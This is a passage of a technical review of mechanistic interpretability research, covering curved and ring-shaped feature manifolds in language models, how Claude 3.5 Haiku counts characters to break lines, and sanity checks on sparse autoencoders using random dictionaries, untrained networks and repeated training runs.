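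In Mistral 7B, a single group represented the months as a complete ring in calendar order. In prompts where a month was the natural continuation, removing that group's part of the activation lowered the model's probability of naming a month from 86 to 41 per cent. In other prompts, adding the group's direction raised it from 6 to 79 per cent, while control directions never raised it above 9 per cent. These edits show that the group carries the concept of a month. They do not test whether position on the ring determines which month the model names, because Dalili and Mahdavi measured only the total probability of all twelve months.

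A group also doesn't have to correspond to a single concept. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within it. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not provide meaningful coordinates inside it, and they often had to interpret groups by hand.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, changed the latent itself. Their latents are quadratic functions of the activation, such as

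$$z = (v_1 \cdot x)^2 + (v_2 \cdot x)^2.$$

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane of a ring of radius 1, this value is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle $\theta$. One latent can therefore respond to the whole ring, and projecting the activation onto $v_1$ and $v_2$ shows its position on the ring. The autoencoder reconstructs $xx^\top$, the products of all pairs of coordinates, instead of $x$. A drawback is that $x$ and $-x$ give the same products, so the latent has the same value for both.

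On the smallest Qwen 3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters), latents that combined several directions gave a lower reconstruction error than latents with one squared direction each. Five dimensions captured most of the combined latents well. One of these latents placed the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. The number of dimensions is low partly because the design allows each latent only a few of the available directions. When Dooms and colleagues lifted that restriction, most latents used nearly all dimensions.

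Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Agreement between individual latents was 15 to 50 per cent, while agreement between the subspaces spanned by all the latents was more than 90 per cent at similar levels of sparsity. This resembles the pattern among Bhalla and colleagues' dictionaries, but agreement on the overall subspace does not show that any single manifold is stable. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

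*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a language model's activation space into many regions and describes the variation within each by a few local directions. The method, a mixture of factor analysers, assumes that every activation comes from one region. Fel and colleagues tested it on sums of artificial shapes, where several shapes are present at once, and found that the method recovered individual shapes with an average $R^2$ of only 0.38. When they added up the contributions of several regions instead of averaging them, this rose to 0.88. Another method improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when they allowed negative values and selected whole blocks. So assuming that concepts add and allowing both signs seem to matter as much as choosing a multidimensional unit.

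Fel and colleagues' evidence from real models comes from vision. They gave each block up to 16 dimensions in DINOv3, an image model, and the blocks used about three on average, as measured by stable rank. Stable rank is a block's total variance divided by the variance of its largest component, so it gives little weight to smaller components. For example, their block for curves in InceptionV1 has 89 per cent of its variance in six dimensions, but its stable rank would be only about 3.4. No comparable estimate from these blocks exists yet for language models.

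### One curve with two uses

Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability should treat whole geometric objects as its basic units, but a small experiment suggests that a model may not use each object as a whole. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a model with a single attention layer to output the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. The learned vectors for the numbers formed a curve. Their first principal component explained 70 per cent of the variance and increased with the number.

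The researchers then replaced part of one number's vector with the same part of a larger number's vector. In 40 per cent of the relevant positions, replacing only the first component made the model treat the original number as larger than it was, but this almost never changed which number the model named. Replacing everything except that component made the model name the larger number in 92 per cent of positions and rarely affected the comparison. The model compared numbers along a straight line, given by the first component, and used the rest of the curve to identify them.

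Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models also represented numbers on curves but compared them along straight directions. They do not claim that this division is common in large models. If it is, a dictionary that recovers the whole curve as one block would describe its shape correctly but miss the two separate parts that the model uses.

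## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

For most of the curves described so far, researchers found the shape first and then tested whether the model used it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) instead starts from a task, studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, determines where to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a curve, and the paper traces how attention heads use that curve.

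### The task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. A model trained on such text has to predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. The model receives only tokens, which aren't labeled with their length, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

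The main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with its space, so the model should start a new line. If the text were about element 50, the next word would be "tin", which needs only 4 and would fit.

For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

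### Ten latents on one curve

The researchers first looked for the count by probing and swapping activations, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They then used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of latents for several layers. They averaged each latent's value at every character count and found ten latents whose averages rose and fell smoothly. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another at about 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten are active, and the latents for higher counts cover wider ranges.

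The researchers next averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages formed a curve that looked like a helix in the first three components and twisted in a more complicated way in the next three. Rebuilding the activations from the ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions. The ten latents therefore tile the curve, much as latents tiled the plain circle.

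The smooth curve is made of averages, so it doesn't show how much individual tokens vary. Classifiers trained to read the count from single activations had a typical error of 5 characters, which means neighbouring counts overlap more than they appear to on the curve.

### Why ripples help

If the model placed the counts along a straight line, as a linear probe that recovered the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 might suggest, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. Either the steps between counts would be tiny or the vectors for large counts would be very long, and the model's normalisation steps remove much of the difference in length.

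Suppose 150 counts must fit into vectors no longer than 1. The table compares four arrangements. The last combines a slow wave with a fast one and places count $n$ at

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 5\theta,\ \sin 5\theta\big), \qquad \theta = 2.4^\circ \times n.$$

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Distance between counts 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
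| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.40 |
| Circle, one turn | 2 | 0.042 | 1.18 |
| Circle, five turns | 2 | 0.209 | 0 |
| Both waves combined | 4 | 0.151 | 0.83 |

Neighbouring counts are 11 times as far apart on the combined curve as on the line. Five turns of a circle separate neighbours even better, but counts 30 apart then share a position. In the combined curve, the slow wave keeps distant counts apart and the fast wave, which appears as ripples, separates neighbours. (The example closes the curve, so that 150 is next to 1. The real curve is open.)

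Because of the ripples, the cosine similarity between the vectors for two character counts falls below zero as the counts move apart, then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the average activations, the probes and the decoder directions. They reproduced it by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

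"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" describes rippled curves as the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinct. The ripples alone are weak evidence for this, because Karkada and colleagues derived similar waves from text statistics. How the model uses the curve is more informative.

### Building the count

The model builds the curve in its first two layers, mostly with attention heads. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector from the current token's activation and a key vector from each earlier token's activation, then takes the most information from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

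Several heads in the first layer attend to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spread their attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of how many tokens the line contains. Each head in effect multiplies that number by about four characters per token and corrects for tokens longer or shorter than average. The output of a single head lies almost on a straight line, and a curve appears only when the outputs of several heads are added together. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

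This makes the counting curve different from the ring of months, which one can compute from a table of word counts. Counting characters helps the model predict its training text, but the model has to calculate the count itself.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Newline tokens also encode the width of the line they end. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current character count. In the model's ordinary activations, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head turns them into queries and keys, the cosines get close to 1, and each width best matches a slightly smaller count. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

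The four-dimensional example shows why the ripples matter here. Suppose a head shifts every count forward by five characters. With only the slow wave, the cosine between count $i$ and width $k$ is then

$$\cos\big(2.4^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\big).$$

It is 1 when five characters remain, but still 0.99 when eight remain, as in the line about aluminum. With both waves, the value for eight drops to 0.90, so the head can distinguish the two cases more easily. If the model stored each count as a single number, the head could only multiply count by width, and the product would have no peak where the two match.

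This is better evidence that the arrangement matters than the edits to the ring of weekdays, which might have worked with the days in another order. In a few dimensions, one matrix can shift all the counts by the same number of characters only if their arrangement is regular enough. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most rippled curves, including those from their own simulation, don't allow this. Curves made of sine and cosine waves do allow it, and such waves explained at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

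A single boundary head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different shifts. Their outputs add up to a curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced, and two components account for 92 per cent of its variance.

### Will the next word fit?

About 90 per cent of the way through the model, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next token vary in perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, using three dimensions, and it predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

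In the aluminum example, the latent with the most influence on the output fires when the next word would overflow the line. Its two main inputs are a latent that promotes the word "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

This last step is the least complete part of the account. It doesn't explain how the model handles words made of several tokens. Haiku's predictions at the end of a line also differ a good deal from its predictions for the same text without newlines, so it does more than shift probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit.

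### Editing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace in two ways. When they removed it from one early layer, predictions suffered greatly only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the count in the aluminum example from 42 to other values $c$ by replacing one average activation with another:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They made this edit to the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower so that the two counts were consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to control whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters also changed the prediction.

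The researchers also used what they had learned about the heads to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the newline. This disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction came mostly from code, and the amount of disruption was correlated with how much of the heads' attention the strings drew away.

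### Ten latents or one curve

The latents and the curve describe the same activity, apart from reconstruction error, but the curve is simpler. If there are ten latents for the count and ten for the width, describing a boundary head takes a table of 100 interactions, while describing it with the curves takes one shift. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of a latent-by-latent description a "complexity tax".

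However, the researchers probably would not have found the curve without the latents, which showed that count and width are separate quantities and that the width is stored on newline tokens. Dozens of latents at first seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only by using the artificially wrapped text.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that separate latents are the basic units. It applies PCA to the values of 12 latents on the 366 days of the year and obtains a curve. Each latent has its own axis in this calculation, so the curve comes entirely from which latents are active together and how strongly. Although the latents were chosen by inspection, the example shows that a curve doesn't require related decoder directions. In Haiku, however, the cosines between decoder directions have the rippled pattern, and the boundary heads depend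 on how the directions for count and width line up, neither of which would appear in a list of active latents.

Dictionaries of three sizes had count latents with very similar ranges, so the number of latents is fairly stable in this case. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence against the runaway tiling that Michaud and colleagues feared, and suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point for the ranges. But there was some splitting, with three latents that fire at roughly 20 to 45 characters: one at all line widths, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the end of the line. Counting latents would therefore still overstate the number of positions the model distinguishes.

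### The curve in open models

The original work studied one closed model on one narrow task. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in several families of open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best $R^2$ of a linear probe | Layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |
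| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia model. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more. The stronger models had smooth curves, and public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B had latents that each peak at a certain count. Three components captured most of the variance, and the layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Haiku. These results are only correlational.

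In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the curve made one turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the wrapped text. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's curve does not begin a second turn even when lines are up to 300 characters long. So 155 is probably not a unit in which the model counts, and a perfect helix describes the curve well only over the range used to fit it.

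Todd and colleagues also found causal evidence that Llama uses the count. Removing the count's three main components raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. They then trained a small add-on to the model to make the curve a cleaner helix, without training it on correct line breaks. The average error across all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training a single direction to give the count did almost as well, at 7.9. When they copied only the cleaner helix into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes outside the helix. The evidence that Llama uses the count is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it needs a helix.

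The comparison of two aligned curves also occurs in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given number of words. They found three heads whose output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. In a second task, the model saw two random strings of the same length and had to predict where a third would end. The heads' keys for the target length and queries for the current position lay on matching curves, as in Haiku. The same heads were active near the ends of tweets and in text tables.

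Other ordered quantities fit the pattern less well. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studied bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth, one component accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance between the averages for different depths. But in Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical, so this component may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. For the size of numbers, the averages needed four or five components and followed no clear order. None of the main latents in the Gemma models rose or fell steadily with size.

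All these studies began with a quantity that the researchers could label on every token. Gurnee and colleagues call their result an existence proof, not a general recipe. Researchers can average activations for each character count only because characters are easy to count. It is much less clear what they would average over for a concept such as scientific uncertainty.

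## Tests with random dictionaries, random networks and repeated training

Researchers can check latents for character counts against exact labels, but most latents have no such label. For those, they rely on whether the latent looks interpretable and how its dictionary scores on benchmarks. Several groups have tested how reliable this evidence is by replacing part of the system with random numbers or retraining the dictionary, then looking at what changed.

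### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with three restricted kinds. In the frozen-decoder kind, the decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen-encoder kind, a random direction determines what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder kind, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

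The main tests used dictionaries of 73,728 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To score interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents from the texts that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to tell 50 activating texts from 50 random ones. Sparse probing uses labelled examples to choose the latent that best indicates a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how well that latent classifies new examples. Causal editing copies latent values from one name to another. After a successful edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

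The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures do not all belong to the same baseline, as the results for one architecture (BatchTopK with 160 active latents) show:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
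| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions with the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, evenly spread directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, evenly spread directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully frozen decoder almost matches the trained one on probing but does much worse on editing and reconstruction. Across two models and three layers, fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. So the baselines do not fully match trained dictionaries, though the gaps are surprisingly small.

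The tests explain part of this. Probing picks the best of 73,728 latents, and among that many, some random latents are bound to correlate with any broad concept. The editing test trains a mask that selects which latents to copy, so it can find a useful combination even when no single latent is meaningful. The benchmarks may also be too noisy to separate good dictionaries from bad ones. Chanin audited the standard suite, SAEBench, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of its metrics should not be used and that the others vary more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

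Other tests show a clearer difference between trained and random dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match terms for the same thing across languages and databases. On its biomedical tasks, a trained dictionary of 131,072 latents beat a random one by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the right match always comes first. The random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on every task. Both dictionaries had the same average number of active latents, but 11 per cent of the random dictionary's latents never fired, so a better random dictionary might narrow the gap.

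### Readable labels on random directions

A map of latents from the frozen decoder can't contain learned neighbourhoods, because the decoder's directions are random. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosines between evenly spread random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the nearest of 73,727 others typically has a cosine of only about 0.09. The latents may still have readable labels, because the encoder has learned when each one should fire. Sensible labels on a map are therefore no evidence that the positions mean anything, unless neighbours also have related meanings.

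The soft-frozen decoder is a much weaker control for geometry. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions are practically certain not to align with any given feature, since a random direction has almost no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of it. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular feature $f$:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f.$$

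That is about 29 standard deviations above chance. If a hundred latents all added the same $f$, their pairwise cosines would be 0.36, four times the cosine between nearest random neighbours, and they would form a tight group on a map. If they added points from a ring instead, PCA could reveal the ring. The soft-frozen decoder's good scores could therefore depend on learned geometry. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

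This matters because the interpretability score of 0.88 that they highlight comes from a soft-frozen dictionary. They report that scores also stayed high with fully frozen directions. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7, so learning when each latent should fire contributes a good deal to the scores.

Korznikov and colleagues did not test clusters or manifolds, but their baselines could be used to do so. One baseline, a frozen encoder whose directions have the covariance of real activations, is close to the stricter null model that was missing from the analysis of document-level groups in Gemma-2-2B. The layer would need to be chosen carefully, because this baseline explained only 11 per cent of the variance in layer 12, compared with 52 per cent in layer 19.

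### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction implies the right features, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

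In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If they were exactly the most frequent, 7 to 9 per cent of the features would account for 50 to 59 per cent of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43 per cent would account for almost 99 per cent. The failure is therefore less severe than the share of recovered features suggests, but a map would still miss most of the rare concepts or show mixtures in their place.

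The test also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, Garg and colleagues' formula for non-linear decoding, $k\log(m/k)$, gives about 100 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, which is all the test has. For 160 active latents out of 73,728, it gives about 1,000, less than half of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. TopK's success shows that recovery was possible, but on real activations frozen TopK dictionaries again scored close to trained ones, so its advantage did not carry over.

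A dictionary that fails to recover the features can still contain information about them. In another artificial test, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained TopK decoder to start a slower, classical method of dictionary learning. The trained decoder began with a score of 0.87 for matching the true factors and reached 0.94 in five rounds, while a random start began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same score.

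### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the dictionaries normally but randomised the language model. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random weights of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so even repeated words had different inputs.

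Interpretability scores for the largest model were about the same with random weights as with trained ones, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The gap in interpretability was wider for the smallest models, which fits with Bricken and colleagues finding the latents from their shuffled one-layer network hard to interpret.

The main difference was that latents from the random models were less abstract. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent ideas that many words can express. In the random models it stayed low, so most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. These latents score well because they are easy to describe.

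Structure survives partly because a random matrix keeps sparse combinations sparse. If an input is $x = Dz$, where few entries of $z$ are active, multiplying by weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the strengths in $z$, so a dictionary can be trained to look for the new directions as before. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers with ReLU even made some inputs easier to describe sparsely. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

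The same argument can be extended to the patterns in earlier sections, which they did not examine. A large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so a model with trained embeddings and otherwise random weights might keep the ring of months already present in the word vectors. With random embeddings, the months would start out almost perpendicular to one another. Latents for "def" and "return" would still fire in the same blocks of text, however, because both words are common in code, so Li and colleagues' group for code and mathematics could partly reappear in an untrained network. Recomputing their groups in an untrained Gemma would show how much of the pattern depends on training. Comparing the firing groups with the decoder directions in that model would also give a better baseline than shuffled labels.

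### Repeated training

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

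An early account by the research group EleutherAI reported that about 53 per cent of latents were shared between training runs, for dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on a layer of Pythia-160M. The version published at ICLR 2026 gives 42 per cent for the same layer and dictionary size, and 30 per cent for dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

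Smaller dictionaries agree more across repeated training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93 per cent agreement for dictionaries with 15 latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, agreement fell from 92 per cent with 512 latents to 87 per cent with 4,096 and 55 per cent with 32,768. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, training for longer, using fewer active latents, and using ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK also increased agreement.

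Slow-moving decoder directions could explain some of the mismatches. Korznikov and colleagues found that many directions in a JumpReLU dictionary were still close to their random starting points after 10 per cent of training, when reconstruction was already close to its final quality. Suppose two runs each have a latent of the form $0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$ for the same feature $f$, with unrelated starting directions $r$. The cosine between the two latents is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they count as different. To reach a cosine of 0.7, each latent would need a component of at least 0.84 along $f$.

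Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that all of its dictionaries started from the same random seed. Agreement between two of these dictionaries may therefore come partly from their shared starting weights.

The choice of seed can also change causal results. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests directions from 15 dictionaries for a model of astronomical images. All of them had a larger effect than random directions of the same length, but changing only the seed moved the effect by up to 18.4 percentage points.

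### Whether different latents describe the same manifold

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many arrangements of latents can cover the same manifold. If so, a failure to match is weak evidence about whether the manifold belongs to the model.

For a simple ring, however, rotating the latents would not cause a mismatch. If each run places four latents evenly around a circle, every latent is within 45 degrees of one from the other run, so their cosine is at least 0.71, just above the threshold. With 24 latents, the cosine is at least 0.99. Rotation is a better explanation for mismatches when a concept fills more dimensions. Suppose a concept fills ten dimensions and each run covers it with 20 latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each of ten perpendicular axes. A latent's best match in a randomly rotated copy then has an average cosine of about 0.6, and the cosine can be as low as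 0.32.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 to look for shared subspaces. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents fired less often, mattered less for reconstruction, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

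The unstable latents differed from run to run, but the directions in which they varied most were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues concluded that many runs learn different axes within the same region. That region's effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions use, was 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions if the total is GPT-2 small's 768. Any two subspaces that large overlap a great deal by chance, so the similarity is not evidence for a shared ring or any other particular manifold.

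They also built artificial data with 80 unrestricted features and 20 features confined to a plane. The unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, and those in the plane about a quarter of the time. Nearly all the latents for the plane would have matched, as on the circle, if they had stayed in the plane and covered it evenly, so many had probably mixed in directions from outside it.

Finding the cluster or manifold separately in each run and comparing the results would give more useful evidence. Bhalla and colleagues came close to this when they found that dictionaries of different types agreed better on the points of one manifold than on single latents. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than individual features, but this is still a conjecture for co-activation clusters.

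Training the dictionary repeatedly can also reveal an untrained model when readable labels do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply, while automatic interpretability scores could still be high. However, stable latents may still reflect a systematic effect of the training objective, such as absorption, which can recur in every run.

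### Removing the subspace of dense latents

Sun and colleagues tested whether the very frequent latents that complicated the co-activation studies depend on the activations or are a side effect of training. They took the dense latents, those that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens, from a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new dictionary on the remainder. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents. When they removed the subspace of an equal number of less frequent latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

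The result favours the view that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, because an objective that produced a set number of them from any input should have produced new ones in the remaining dimensions. Their form, however, depends partly on the dictionary. Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent can't be negative and the dictionary therefore needs two to represent both directions along a line. If the latents in such a pair each fire on 30 per cent of tokens and never together, their phi coefficient is −0.43. This looks like a strong relation between two concepts, but it comes from a single quantity in the model.

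Sun and colleagues also found causal roles for some dense latents. Removing one of them changed the spread of the model's next-token predictions far more than removing random latents did. Several pairs in the middle layers seemed to track the current topic, and pushing the activation towards one latent of a pair shifted the generated text towards the topic on which that latent had been firing. The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

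Researchers could test a co-activation cluster the same way, by removing the axis between prose and code from Gemma-2-2B's activations, retraining the dictionary, and checking whether Li and colleagues' broad groups return. Apparently nobody has published such a test.

### What each control can exclude

A pattern has four possible origins: the text, the model, the objective, and the measure or projection. A control excludes one of them by showing that it could not have produced the pattern alone. An untrained network is the most informative single control because it keeps the text, the objective and the measure the same. If the pattern disappears in the untrained network, those three are not enough to produce it without training. The trained model may still have learned the pattern from word statistics, so a separate test must change the text to check this.

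Comparisons of whole clusters are rare. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies UMAP and HDBSCAN to sparse latents and baseline latents from a transformer trained on neural recordings. The sparse latents responded to a narrower range of visual patterns. This comparison measures how selective the latents are but doesn't test whether the clusters could be artefacts.

| Control | Origin it can exclude | Use on co-activation clusters or manifolds |
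|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or random directions | Measure or projection, if the pattern disappears | Document-level groups in Gemma-2-2B; order of the months in word embeddings |
| Frozen random decoder | Measure or projection, if a map of directions loses the pattern | No published study |
| Frozen random encoder | Measure and broad covariance, if co-activation groups disappear | No published study |
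| Untrained network | Text, objective and measure without training, if the pattern disappears | No published study with latents |
| Another random seed | Accidents of one training run, but not systematic effects of the objective | No published study of co-activation clusters; partial evidence for manifolds from different dictionary types |
| Subspace removed before retraining | Objective, if the latents do not return | Dense latents only; no published study of clusters or manifolds |
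| Raw activations without a dictionary | Objective, if the pattern is already there | Days, months and character counts |
| Changed text and a retrained language model | Text, if the pattern does not follow the change | No published study; edited word counts for embeddings only |
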